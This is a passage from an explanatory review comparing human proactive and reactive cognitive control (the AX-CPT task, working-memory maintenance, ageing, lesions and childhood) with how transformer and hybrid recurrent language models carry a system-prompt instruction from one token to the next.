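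While the cue is visible, evidence about it accumulates. During the gap, the memory of it fades and picks up noise. If *λ* is the rate of fading and *t* is the length of the gap, then on average

evidence left = evidence at the start of the gap × e^(−*λt*)

If the evidence decays at a rate of 0.1 per second, 67 per cent of it remains after a four-second gap, compared with 14 per cent at a rate of 0.5 per second. When the probe appears, the person takes in evidence about it and retrieves evidence about the cue from memory. She presses a button when the combined evidence for it reaches a threshold.

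In this model, proactive control means taking in the cue strongly and forgetting it slowly, while reactive control means taking it in weakly, forgetting it quickly and retrieving it strongly when the probe appears. The two modes are different settings of the same mechanism, so a person can use any mixture of them.

Shvartsman and colleagues then asked which mixture earns the most reward per unit of time. They fixed how quickly the simulated person forgets, and how much evidence she can process at once after the probe appears. She could choose how to divide this capacity between retrieving the cue and examining the probe, and how much evidence to require before responding. They found the best policy for 900 combinations of forgetting rate and capacity, and scored it from performance on AY and BX trials:

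- If the memory of the cue had faded completely by the time the probe appeared, the best policy was reactive, whatever the capacity.
- If some of the memory remained, the best policy was more proactive when capacity was low and more reactive when it was high.

The second result probably occurs because people who retrieve and process information quickly lose little by waiting for the probe, while slower people gain more from whatever they have kept in mind.

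This seems to conflict with Braver's report that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, showed more activity during the delay, while people with lower fluid intelligence showed more at the probe. The two findings may be compatible, because "capacity" in the model is the speed of processing after the probe appears, and the ability to hold on to the cue is a separate quantity, the forgetting rate. If people with high fluid intelligence forget the cue more slowly, the model could also predict more proactive behaviour from them.

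The analysis leaves out the main drawback that Braver attributes to proactive control. The simulated person can't forget less by trying harder, and remembering the cue takes nothing away from other tasks. The simulated task also differs slightly from the usual AX-CPT. BY trials require the same button as AX trials, so a Y no longer determines the answer on its own and the person needs the cue on every trial. The results therefore provide more support for the general point that a fading memory and limited processing can make a mixture of modes sensible than for any particular prediction about the standard task.

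In this model, the remembered cue has an effect only once the probe appears, when it gives the decision a head start. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does much more than this to maintain a goal.

### Whether maintenance needs continuous firing

The idea that neurons hold information by staying active comes largely from recordings in monkeys. When a monkey has to remember where a light flashed and look there a few seconds later, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex fire during the wait. In 2018 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposing articles about what this firing shows.

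Constantinidis and colleagues defended persistent firing as the basis of working memory, the short-term store for information in use. They argued that activity during the delay represents the remembered item and determines how well the animal performs. For example, if the activity drifts towards neurons that represent a neighbouring location, the monkey tends to look too far in that direction. They also argued that the recordings don't fit models in which memory depends on rhythmic firing, or only on temporary changes in the connections between neurons.

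Lundqvist, Herman and Miller agreed that neurons fire during the delay, but questioned whether the firing is persistent. Most of the evidence for persistent firing comes from averages over many trials, and averaging can hide gaps. If a neuron fires in one short burst per trial, at a different moment each time, the average over a hundred trials will look like low, continuous activity, even though the neuron was silent for most of every trial. The researchers pointed out that activity on single trials often comes in short, scattered bursts. They suggested that each burst temporarily alters the connections between neurons, and that these alterations hold the memory until the next burst. Such a system would use less energy, and could hold several items by reactivating them at different times.

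Gaps in one neuron's firing don't rule out persistent activity, because other neurons may fire during those gaps and keep the population continuously active. To rule it out, researchers would need to record from enough neurons at once to show that the whole group falls silent while the memory survives.

Mark Stokes proposed in 2015 that altered connections between neurons can hold a memory without any distinctive firing, which is called "activity-silent" memory. He compared finding such a memory to using sonar, which sends out a pulse and examines the echo. In 2017 Wolff, Stokes and colleagues tested this in people remembering two tilted patterns, one of which they would need later than the other. Electrical recordings from the scalp seemed to contain no trace of the pattern needed later. But when the researchers flashed an uninformative image, the brain's response to it contained information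 about that pattern.

In 2021, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte reanalysed the recordings, which had looked like strong evidence for silent storage. Using more sensitive methods, they detected the supposedly silent pattern in ongoing activity before any flash. It had probably been too faint for the original analysis to detect. The experiment therefore no longer shows that a memory can survive on altered connections alone, though such connections may still contribute to working memory.

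Beukers, Hamin, Norman and Cohen question whether some working-memory tasks need maintenance at all. In the *n*-back task, people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. Researchers often treat this as a standard test of holding information in mind, partly because people do worse when they have to look back three places than two. Beukers and colleagues trained a neural network that could not hold anything in working memory between items. It could only store each event in episodic memory, the long-term memory for particular experiences, and retrieve earlier events that resembled the current one. The network also did worse at three places than at two, and it made human-like errors when an item matched one in the wrong position. This happened because older events are harder to place in time, not because the network had reached a capacity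 limit.

The network shows that these errors don't prove people are maintaining anything, although they might be. The same caution applies to the AX-CPT, because people could retrieve the cue from episodic memory once the probe appears.

### When a stored goal starts to matter

If the brain maintains goals in frequent bursts of activity, the distinction between proactive and reactive control changes little, because a goal that keeps becoming active can still affect what a person notices and prepares. Silent storage is harder to classify. Suppose the only trace of a B during the gap after it is a change in some connections. When the X appears, those connections might immediately direct its signal towards the non-target button. The person would then respond quickly and correctly, as in proactive control, even though no goal had been active during the gap. Alternatively, the X might first have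 to revive the memory of the B while the habit of pressing the target button was already gaining strength. That would be reactive control, which would usually be slower.

In both cases the goal was available throughout the gap but didn't yet influence anything, so finding where the brain stores a goal doesn't reveal which mode it is using. This also makes the magnetic-pulse experiment ambiguous. A pulse just after the cue could prevent the brain from keeping the cue active, but it could equally disrupt a memory that the person would otherwise have retrieved later. Sustained fMRI activity is better evidence of preparation, but fMRI is too slow to distinguish continuous firing from bursts, and the activity may reflect general alertness.

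To demonstrate proactive control, researchers need to show that the particular goal has an effect before anything has brought it back to mind. An example would be turning down the late meeting to leave time for the milk.

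## Ageing, frontal damage and memory load

Keeping a goal active takes mental capacity and, on Braver's account, depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex. People with less capacity, or whose prefrontal cortex works less well, should therefore prepare less and rely more on recalling the goal when they need it. Researchers have looked for this pattern in older adults, patients with frontal damage, young children, and healthy young adults who have more to remember than usual. Most of the evidence comes from older adults, and researchers disagree about what it means.

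### The original claim about ageing

The claim that older people rely less on proactive control began as a prediction from a computer model. In *Context Processing in Older Adults*, Braver, Barch and colleagues (2001) used a neural network with a dopamine gate like the one Braver and Cohen had described in 2000. Earlier research had linked ageing to shrinkage of the frontal cortex and a loss of dopamine receptors there. When the researchers weakened dopamine's effect in the network, its memory of the cue became less reliable and faded faster. The network then made more BX errors and fewer AY errors. The prediction of fewer AY errors was bold, because older people rarely outperform young people on timed laboratory tasks.

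To test it, they gave the classic AX-CPT, with 4.9 seconds between cue and probe, to 175 people aged 18 to 39 and 81 people aged 65 to 85. All the young participants were men, compared with under half of the older ones, because the sessions were part of a drug trial that excluded young women.

In the basic version of the task, older adults made somewhat more BX errors and somewhat fewer AY errors than young men, but this difference in pattern was not statistically significant. The age difference was clearer in response times. Older adults were slower overall, especially on BX trials, but as fast as the young men on AY trials. After the researchers adjusted for speed on BY trials, greater age was associated with faster AY responses.

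Two harder versions of the task helped to identify the cause. In one, three distracting letters appeared during the gap, and participants had to press the non-target button for each. Older adults now made significantly more BX errors and significantly fewer AY errors than the young. In the other, the researchers deleted 85 per cent of the pixels in every letter. People made more mistakes, but the age differences on AY and BX trials did not grow. These differences therefore depended on how hard it was to hold on to the cue, not just on how hard the task was. This is the study's best evidence for a problem with maintaining the cue. It doesn't show whether older adults lost the cue during the gap or took it in weakly to begin with, because the researchers did not include a short gap for comparison.

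*Age-related decline in cognitive control* (Manard, Carabin and colleagues, 2014) describes a later AX-CPT experiment by Braver's group with a slightly different result. Older adults were more accurate than young adults on AY trials and equally accurate but slower on BX trials, which is the pattern expected of successful reactive control.

### Training older adults to prepare

The 2001 study did not measure brain activity, but Braver's group later scanned people doing the AX-CPT. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex were active mainly after the cue in young adults and mainly after the probe in older adults. *Flexible neural mechanisms of cognitive control within human prefrontal cortex* (Braver, Paxton and colleagues, 2009) describes attempts to change this pattern in both groups. The researchers trained older adults in a strategy for using the cue, and activity in some of these regions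 shifted towards the cue period, as in the young. When young adults did the task under the threat of losing money, activity in some of the same regions shifted towards the probe.

If a training session can move older adults towards proactive control, they can't have lost the ability altogether. They may be less inclined to use it unprompted. A financial penalty made young adults more reactive, presumably without reducing their mental capacity, which supports this interpretation.

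The contribution of the training itself is less clear. *Effects of environmental support and strategy training* (2006) reports that older adults' use of the cue also improved with extended practice and less explicit instruction, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the change. As with the students Gonthier and colleagues trained, extra activity after the cue could reflect a prepared finger movement as well as a maintained goal.

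### Whether older adults stop preparing

If ageing replaced proactive control with reactive control, older adults should do worse on BX trials than on AY trials. *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging* tested this in 2025 with 75 students with an average age of 18 and 231 people aged 60 to 95. Every age group was slower and less accurate on AY trials than on BX trials, so every group had a positive proactive behavioural index.

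| Age group | Average index (response times) | Average index (errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| 60–69 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| 70–79 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| 80 and over | +0.16 | +0.22 |

All three older groups had a significantly lower index than the students for response times, but the groups did not differ significantly for errors. People over 80 were no less proactive than people in their sixties. This conflicts with an earlier report from Braver's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that problems in using the cue grew worse with age, and worse still with Alzheimer-type dementia.

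General slowing might account for part of the difference in response times. Suppose a student takes 545 milliseconds on AY trials and 355 on BX trials, which gives an index of +0.21. People in their sixties are about 150 milliseconds slower than the students on average. If ageing adds that much to every response, the times become 695 and 505, and the index falls to +0.16 even though the gap between AY and BX trials is still 190 milliseconds. If ageing instead multiplied every response time by the same factor, the index would not change. A lower response-time index is therefore weak evidence that older people prepare less.

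The errors could also have more than one explanation. Students made errors on 10 per cent of AY trials, compared with 5 per cent for people in their sixties. The older group may have prepared less after an A, or they may have been better at stopping a response they had prepared. In a separate task, people had to hold back a key press on some trials, and students failed to do so 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for people in their seventies. Older adults may also be more cautious, responding more slowly to avoid errors. Caution fits the 2025 results, in which all the older groups were slower than the students on AY trials, but it explains the 2001 results poorly, because older adults were as fast as the young on these trials.

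According to Bugg (2014), Braver's group has treated two findings in older adults as key evidence of a proactive deficit: fewer AY errors and more missed targets on AX trials. But in the 2001 study, the age difference in missed targets grew about as much when the letters were hard to see as when distractors filled the gap between cue and probe, so missed targets are not a specific sign of failing to maintain the cue.

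Some recent results do support the original claim. In *Cognitive Control in Young and Older Adults*, Truong, Kandasamy and Yang (2021) gave the letter task to 54 young and 55 older adults. The average error index was −0.32 for the older adults and +0.02 for the young, so the older group leaned clearly towards reactive control. In a second experiment, the cues were male and female faces instead of letters, and older adults' response times were as proactive as those of the young. A cue that is easy to classify and remember may be enough to make older people prepare.

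The length of the gap may explain why these results differ from those of 2025. Truong and colleagues used a five-second gap, close to the one in 2001, but participants in the 2025 study had to hold the cue for only two seconds after it disappeared. Braver and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that if older people have trouble maintaining the cue, age differences should shrink when the gap is short, so a two-second gap is a lenient test of maintenance.

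People also had 1.75 seconds to respond in Truong and colleagues' study, but 2.5 seconds in the 2025 study. Truong and colleagues counted a missing response as an error, so they would have marked someone wrong who thought back correctly but too slowly. To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary only the gap within one experiment.

Older adults may also find the AX-CPT difficult for reasons unrelated to preparation. Berger, Richards and Davelaar (2019), in *Preserved Proactive Control in Ageing*, point out that participants must remember a two-part rule and keep track of the last letter, and that both abilities decline with age. They used a simpler task, in which people named the emotion on a face that sometimes had a conflicting word printed across it, such as "happy" on an angry face. In one block, three-quarters of the faces carried emotion words, which should encourage people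 to prepare to ignore them. In another, three-quarters carried only a row of x's. Older adults used proactive control successfully when the task called for it, both in this experiment and in a second one that reversed the roles of faces and words.

Ball et al. (2023) point out in *Dissociating proactive and reactive control in older adults* that other experiments varying how common conflict is throughout a Stroop list have also failed to find the predicted difficulty in older adults. The 2025 study included a similar task, but its results are hard to interpret because people in their sixties adjusted most to frequent conflict when measured by response times and least when measured by errors.

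Two further results suggest that age differences in proactive control partly reflect broader abilities. When Truong and colleagues adjusted for scores on a test of switching between sorting rules, the age difference in the error index disappeared. Manard and colleagues gave 80 young and 80 older adults a memory task in which misleading items were either common or rare. They also compared smaller groups of young and older people matched for fluid intelligence or processing speed. They concluded that these abilities account for at least part of the decline in proactive control. These results do not show that older people maintain goals as well as young people do, because if ageing weakens maintenance by reducing general capacity, adjusting for capacity will hide a real effect of age.

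Taken together, the studies suggest a difference of degree between older and young adults. Older adults seem to prepare less when the cue is arbitrary and they have to remember it for several seconds, but they can prepare, and in many tasks they do so without training. The 2025 study may understate the effects of ageing, because its volunteers were fairly well educated and the researchers excluded 24 older people who scored low on a cognitive screening test. Even so, a healthy 75-year-old will not necessarily rely on reactive control.

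### Direct evidence from frontal damage

None of these studies can show that the prefrontal cortex is *necessary* for proactive control, because ageing affects the whole brain. People with schizophrenia tend to be more reactive on the AX-CPT, and Mäki-Marttunen, Hagen and Espeseth (2019) note in *Task context load induces reactive cognitive control* that some researchers attribute this to reduced activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex. But schizophrenia also affects more than one brain region, so this evidence has the same limitation. Scans of healthy people can show which regions are active during preparation, but not whether preparation would fail without that activity. To test that, researchers need to study people with damage to a known part of the prefrontal cortex, or briefly disrupt it in healthy people.

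The most relevant lesion study, described in an abstract reposted by Physician's Weekly, tested patients with brain damage mostly in right frontal areas. Their overall accuracy and speed were similar to those of matched healthy people, but they made more errors on BX trials and on Stroop trials where the word and colour conflicted. The researchers linked low context sensitivity (d′) to damage in the white matter (nerve fibres) of the right prefrontal region. They concluded that these patients rely less on the earlier cue and more on information that arrives later.

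The result supports a role for right frontal areas in using the cue, but it does not establish which mode of control the damage impaired. Patients would make extra BX errors if they failed to maintain the B, or if they tried to recall it at the probe and couldn't. Context sensitivity doesn't distinguish these cases, because it can rise with better use of either mode. An unusually low rate of AY errors would be a better sign that patients had stopped preparing. Because the relevant damage was to nerve fibres, it may have disrupted the prefrontal cortex's communication with other regions, and not just the prefrontal cortex itself.

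Other lesion evidence is sparse. An experiment summarised in NEJM Clinician tested only seven patients with lateral prefrontal damage and seven matched controls. Participants watched for a target that followed either a random series of stimuli or a series that predicted it perfectly. According to the summary, experimental support for a prefrontal role in using context had been limited until then. This task can show whether patients benefit from a predictive sequence, but it lacks the opposing AY and BX trials that help separate proactive from reactive control.

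Brain stimulation provides a second kind of causal evidence, but the magnetic-pulse experiment by D'Ardenne and colleagues can't distinguish failed maintenance from failed retrieval. Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues also cite work by Gómez-Ariza, Martín and Morales in which passing a weak electrical current through the scalp during a task influenced which control mode people used. Such currents spread widely, so they are an imprecise way to test one region.

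There is therefore little direct evidence that prefrontal damage selectively impairs proactive control. The lesion and stimulation results fit Braver's account, but they also fit the view that the prefrontal cortex helps people use context whether they maintain it or retrieve it. A stronger test would compare patients with lateral prefrontal damage to patients with similar amounts of damage elsewhere, and measure both speed and accuracy on AY and BX trials at short and long gaps.

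### Giving healthy young adults more to remember

An experiment can isolate the role of capacity by changing the task instead of comparing groups of people. Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues increased the number of letters that counted as an A in their AX-CPT from one in the easiest version to five in the hardest, so participants had to keep a longer list of rules in mind. The mix of trials stayed the same.

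The researchers first tested 149 people online, each with one, three or five target cues. With five cues, but not with one or three, people made more errors on BX trials than on AY trials. Context sensitivity fell from 5.07 with one target cue to 3.98 with five. But people also made more errors on AX and BY trials with five target cues than with one, so the longer list made the task harder in general.

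Next, 31 adults did the task in a scanner with one and with five target cues, using silhouettes of people instead of letters. BX errors rose with five cues, and this time the other kinds of errors did not change significantly. As the researchers had predicted, with more target cues, part of the right lateral prefrontal cortex became less active after a B cue and more active when the probe appeared.

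Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues conclude that the extra load made people more reactive. The shift in brain activity supports this conclusion, but the behaviour only partly fits it. A reactive shift should reduce AY errors and slow BX responses, but load did neither in the scanner, and it did not affect response times online either. A simpler explanation for the BX errors is that people sometimes mistook a B for one of the five target cues. They could then have prepared in advance and kept the cue in mind, but still pressed the wrong button.

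The imaging result is the better evidence for a change of mode, because mistaking the cue would not obviously move brain activity from the cue to the probe. It isn't conclusive, though, since the cue and probe were only about three seconds apart, a short gap for a signal as slow as fMRI's. The shift also appeared only in the nine participants who had been proactive with a single target cue, which makes sense if the others had less preparation to give up. But the researchers grouped people by their errors on about 12 AY and 12 BX trials each, which is too few to classify individuals with confidence.

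### From reactive to proactive control in childhood

Young children have limited working memory and an immature prefrontal cortex, so on Braver's account they should start out mainly reactive and become more proactive as they grow. *Age-related changes in the temporal dynamics of executive control* (Lucenet and Blaye, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that used pupil size to track mental effort during a picture version of the AX-CPT. Eight-year-olds showed effort between the cue and the probe, as if they were holding on to the cue. Three-and-a-half-year-olds showed none until the probe appeared, and their effort then peaked on BX trials.

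To find out when the change happens, Lucenet and Blaye tested 29 five-year-olds and 28 six-year-olds with drawings of animals. Both groups made errors on about a third of AY trials, but five-year-olds made errors on 26 per cent of BX trials and six-year-olds on 10 per cent. The six-year-olds therefore showed a clear proactive pattern of errors, while the five-year-olds as a group showed no clear pattern.

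Lucenet and Blaye divided the five-year-olds in half by the difference between their AY and BX errors. One half looked proactive and the other reactive, but Lucenet and Blaye acknowledge that this may exaggerate the contrast, since they then compared the halves on that same difference. Both halves were slower on AY trials than on BX trials, which suggests that even the "reactive" children were preparing some of the time.

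Lengthening the gap from 1.5 to 5.5 seconds made the children's control less effective but did not make it more reactive. They made more errors on both AY and BX trials, so they apparently kept preparing for an X after an A but became worse at using a B.

### Why maintenance gives way first

Maintaining a goal is demanding for older adults, young children and people under load, and maintenance tends to weaken before retrieval does. The clearest case is the later experiment by Braver's group, in which older adults were still accurate on BX trials but took longer to answer. Retrieval needs capacity only briefly, so people with little to spare can often still recall the goal.

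Maintenance can also decline before memory capacity runs out. Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues cite two experiments on this. In one, by Speer, Jacoby and Braver, people became more reactive when they merely expected a heavy memory load. In the other, by Marklund and Persson, people doing a demanding memory task became more proactive when cues warned them of difficult trials ahead. People therefore seem to weigh the effort of preparing against its likely benefit, and an older adult who prepares less may be doing the same.

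In people, a goal can lose its influence because they can no longer maintain it or because maintaining it no longer seems worth the effort, and the errors may look the same in both cases. This complicates any comparison with a language model, for which a long context might be the counterpart of a heavy memory load.

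## What a language model carries from one token to the next

For a long context to affect a language model the way a heavy memory load affects people, the model must maintain something between tokens that the context can crowd out. According to *State over Tokens*, it maintains nothing of the kind, because only the text carries information from one token to the next. Following a single token through the model shows that this claim is true in one sense but misleading in another.

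### One token's path through the layers

Suppose a system prompt says to answer only in French, and a user asks in English for the capital of Italy. The question's last token, a question mark, enters the network as a vector that identifies only the token itself. At each layer, its query determines what information it takes from earlier tokens, its key determines how strongly later tokens will attend to it, and its value is the information they will receive.

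Softmax turns the scores into weights like this:

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / [exp(score(*i*, 1)) + … + exp(score(*i*, *i*))]

If there were only three tokens to attend to, and one attention head scored "French" at 2, "Italy" at 1 and "capital" at 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are calculated with exponentials, which are never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight, however small. Because the weights always sum to 1, an instruction's share tends to fall as the context grows, which is called dilution.

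The model then adds the weighted mixture of values to the question mark's hidden state. A second step, the feed-forward network, transforms the result without drawing on any other token. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h*)
*h* ← *h* + feed-forward(*h*)

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the instruction has worked, "La" is more likely than "The". The program picks "La", adds it to the text, and feeds it into the network's first layer.

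### What the model discards and what it keeps

The hidden state at the top layer is lost at this point. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the network, and that a token from a vocabulary of size *V* carries at most log₂ *V* bits. The model described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) has a hidden state of 3,072 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, so each token carries less than 18 bits. If the hidden state at the question mark already indicated that "Rome" was coming, the word "La" does not contain that information.

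The key-value cache keeps the keys and values from every layer, but whatever the model works out at one layer is available to later tokens only at higher layers. If it settled on "Rome" at layer 40 while processing the question mark, that result could influence the processing of "La" only from layer 41 upwards. To make the result available at lower layers, the model has to write it into the text or work it out again.

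Wang and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models that feed the discarded hidden state back in with the next token. These models matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. A standard transformer therefore discards information it could have used.

Each token can take information only from itself and the tokens before it, so nothing in the conversation can affect the keys and values of the system prompt. The model computes them once, before the user's first message. A woman who learns that the shop shuts early can change her intention from "buy milk" to "buy milk before five". But if a system prompt asks for French and the user later asks for German, the stored vectors for "French" don't change. The switch has to come from the new message, and from later tokens whose queries match it better than they match the old instruction.

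These vectors last only as long as the program keeps them. *LiveMem* (2026) treats the key-value pairs as the transformer's state during use, and notes that the information they carry is lost once the history exceeds the context window. If a model fails to follow its instructions for this reason, the cause is that the instructions are no longer there, not that the model has drifted.

### Whether the cache counts as a state

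The cache is a state even though the model could rebuild it from the text. Similarly, the board is a chess program's state, though the program can rebuild it from the list of moves.

The cache also contains information that the words of the conversation lack. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small language models two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written passage. The models' hidden states along the passage differed depending on the prompt, and the difference shrank as the passage went on. The models compute keys and values from hidden states, so the cached vectors for the passage differed too.

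Suppose a program deletes the system prompt's vectors from the cache but keeps those of the conversation that followed. The remaining vectors could still contain traces of the instruction to answer in French, which a cache rebuilt from the remaining text would lack. Text and cache are therefore interchangeable only while the whole text is present. *State over Tokens* is right that the full text determines everything the model has stored, but wrong if it implies that the model starts each round with only words.

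A model may not use all the information in its cache. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on a letter version of the *n*-back task. The models could attend to every earlier letter, yet their median sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.57 at one place back to 0.52 at six. Like people, they often accepted lures, letters that match one at the wrong distance. At two places back, the models wrongly accepted 79 per cent of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

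When the models missed a true match two places back, their most important attention heads were attending to the wrong place only 16 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that Gong trained on the models' hidden states distinguished true matches from lures almost perfectly, although the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance. Sharpening attention raised d′ by only 0.05, while removing half of the information about the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60.

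The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best, but removing the competing letters helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. A model could therefore store and find an instruction but still fail to follow it because other material interfered. This differs from a person losing a goal during a long delay.

### Gates in a small trained transformer

Later work on the brain added a second gate to the one that Braver and Cohen proposed. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, distinguish an input gate, which selects what enters working memory, from an output gate, which controls which of the items held there influence behaviour.

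In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues looked for both gates in a toy transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. They trained it on a text version of a human memory task with two "registers", each holding one symbol. At every step the model received the word "store" or "ignore", the name of a register and a symbol, and had to indicate whether the symbol matched the one in that register. The new symbol then replaced the old one if the word was "store"; otherwise the register stayed the same.

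The first layer gathered each step's word, register and symbol into one position. In the second layer, items marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention, and items marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. To find the cause, the researchers took a stored item and replaced only its keys with those it would have had if its word had been "ignore". Attention moved away from the item every time. When they instead changed the register in the current query, attention moved to the item in the other register, and the model's answer changed to match. The keys therefore acted as input gates and the queries as output gates.

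The model fixes an item's key when the item arrives, before anyone asks about it, and forms the query only when it has to answer. It therefore marks items for later use but selects among them only when it needs one. This resembles how a person stores an intention in a form that the right cue will match, like the woman who associates the shop sign with milk. The resemblance isn't evidence that the model keeps the item active in between.

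A closed input gate in the model also doesn't keep anything out, although one in the brain is supposed to. Ignored symbols and symbols that later ones have replaced both stay in the cache, and the model learns to give them very little attention.

Not every transformer learns these gates. The researchers trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the rest scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent. Those five tended to do better on the tests of gating, while some of the others failed them badly, so a model can do well on the task without these gates.

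Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) expanded the work under the same title and found that whether models learn gating depends on what the task requires. When each register had its own set of symbols, models could succeed without working out which register a symbol belonged to, and they did not learn output gating. When the ignored symbols also had their own set, models did not learn input gating either. Models that learned both gates were right 99.7 per cent of the time on unfamiliar combinations of symbol and register, compared with 77.2 and 88.6 per cent for the two kinds of model trained on the easier tasks.

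Adding a third register reduced accuracy to 95.4 per cent, even with twice as much training. The transformer had ample room to store three symbols, so the difficulty was in learning to manage them. Models that had first learned to gate two registers learned the three-register task quickly.

These experiments show that attention can learn to do some of what the brain's gates do. They are weak evidence about how a chatbot follows a system prompt, because the models were tiny and learned a single artificial task. Soni and colleagues say it is an open question whether training on other working-memory tasks, including the AX-CPT, would produce similar gates.

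### Models that carry a fixed-size state

Some language models carry a running state in a more ordinary sense. A recurrent model keeps a fixed number of values and updates them at every token, instead of storing separate vectors for each token. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, and hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the update for one type of recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. Its state *S* is a grid of numbers, and at token *t* the layer computes

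Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ
outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are again a query, key and value, and *I* is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the state unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes the whole state fade. β controls how much the layer removes of what it had stored under the current key, and a β of 0.5 erases it completely. The last term of the first line writes the new value.

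The state stays the same size however long the text becomes. In Olmo Hybrid it takes up about 1 megabyte per layer. Standard multi-head attention in a comparable model needs about 500 megabytes per layer for 32,000 tokens, though newer designs need less. But the state can lose information. If α averaged 0.999, an instruction would retain 37 per cent of its original strength after 1,000 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 5,000, much as the memory of the cue fades in Shvartsman and colleagues' model of the AX-CPT. The model can slow this loss by learning to keep α very close to 1 when nothing important is arriving. *Sessa* (2026) proves that Mamba forgets exponentially unless it can hold its state nearly frozen for long stretches.

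What a fixed-size state retains also depends on the content of the text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) used a second network to reconstruct the original text from Mamba's hidden state, and found that Mamba was significantly more likely to forget tokens in mathematical passages, even ones as short as 16 tokens. In *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), every recurrent model failed a test of finding one planted sentence in a long text, while a version of attention with added forgetting was nearly perfect.

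Hybrids avoid much of this loss. Merrill and colleagues compared several models on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. Their transformer baseline, Olmo 3, has full attention in a quarter of its layers, and the other layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those other layers with recurrent ones. Falcon Mamba is purely recurrent.

| Length of text (tokens) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | Falcon Mamba |
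|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.9 | 92.7 | 68.2 |
| 16,000 | 84.1 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| 64,000 | 67.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the hybrid's lead comes from a different method of adapting it to long texts. When both Olmo models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Falcon Mamba also had different training data, so its architecture may not explain all of its decline.

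RULER doesn't measure whether a model keeps to an instruction. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* has the closest comparison, between full attention and a hybrid in which some layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. On IFBench, which tests whether replies follow precise instructions, the hybrid scored 27.2 and full attention 23.1. On two sets of simulated customer-service tasks, the hybrid did better in retail (67.5 against 62.3) and worse in telecoms (21.0 against 32.5). On tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, the windowed versions were significantly worse. A limited window may therefore do little harm to short-range instruction following while making distant material harder to use. These results don't show whether a recurrent state preserves instructions well, because tokens drop out of a window instead of fading as they do in a recurrent state.

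Hybrid models are already in wide use. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, a family of models with up to 397 billion parameters, in which three Gated DeltaNet layers precede each full-attention layer. *Priming* (2026) reports that developers increasingly choose hybrids for agents that work on long tasks.

The two kinds of layer may also do different jobs. In the hybrids that *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines, the recurrent layers construct the query and the attention layers use it to look up information. The state that such a model carries forward therefore helps determine what it retrieves. A goal held in that state could influence retrieval before anything in the latest message calls for it, though the finding concerns retrieval in general and not instructions.

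### Why attention is not reactive control

Reactive control involves both looking up information when needed and keeping the goal inactive until something triggers it, which leaves capacity free in the meantime.

Attention lacks both features. Every head runs at every token, whether or not there is a conflict, so the model needs no counterpart of the anterior cingulate cortex to start the process. Waiting doesn't save effort either, because with full attention the model compares each new query with every stored key, including those of an instruction that won't matter for another thousand tokens. A standard transformer can use more computation on an instruction mainly by writing more tokens, for instance by reasoning about it before answering. The idea that people stop preparing because it isn't worth the effort therefore has no direct counterpart in the processing of a single token.

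*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from similar facts. It likens the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering events, and argues that attention can retrieve information but doesn't control when to retrieve it, what to suppress or what to keep active. On this view, standard attention has no separable equivalent of the brain's gate. Traylor and colleagues' results answer part of this objection, since their model learned through its keys and queries which items to use and which to leave alone. They don't answer the part about timing, because an attention head runs at every token. It can only limit what it retrieves by putting its weight on a token that carries little information, as heads in trained models often do with the first token in the context.

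The operation is constant, but its result varies. An instruction to write dates in a certain format may receive little weight during a discussion of poetry and much more when the model is about to write a date. That would be recall by association, as with the shop sign. A model could also have learned to give an instruction more weight when it conflicts with a habit, though nothing in the architecture requires this.

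### Four tests for following an instruction

The architecture leaves both modes possible, so researchers have to examine what models actually do with an instruction. Four questions separate the possibilities:

| | If the model keeps the goal active | If the model brings the goal back when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the model represent the goal before it needs it? | Yes | Not necessarily, beyond the stored instruction |
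| 2. Does the goal shape the processing of material that arrives before then? | Yes | No |
| 3. Does the behaviour survive removal of the original instruction? | Yes, if later tokens have absorbed the goal | No, if the goal has to come from the instruction itself |
| 4. Does conflict trigger retrieval? | No, the goal is already active | Yes, or another cue does |

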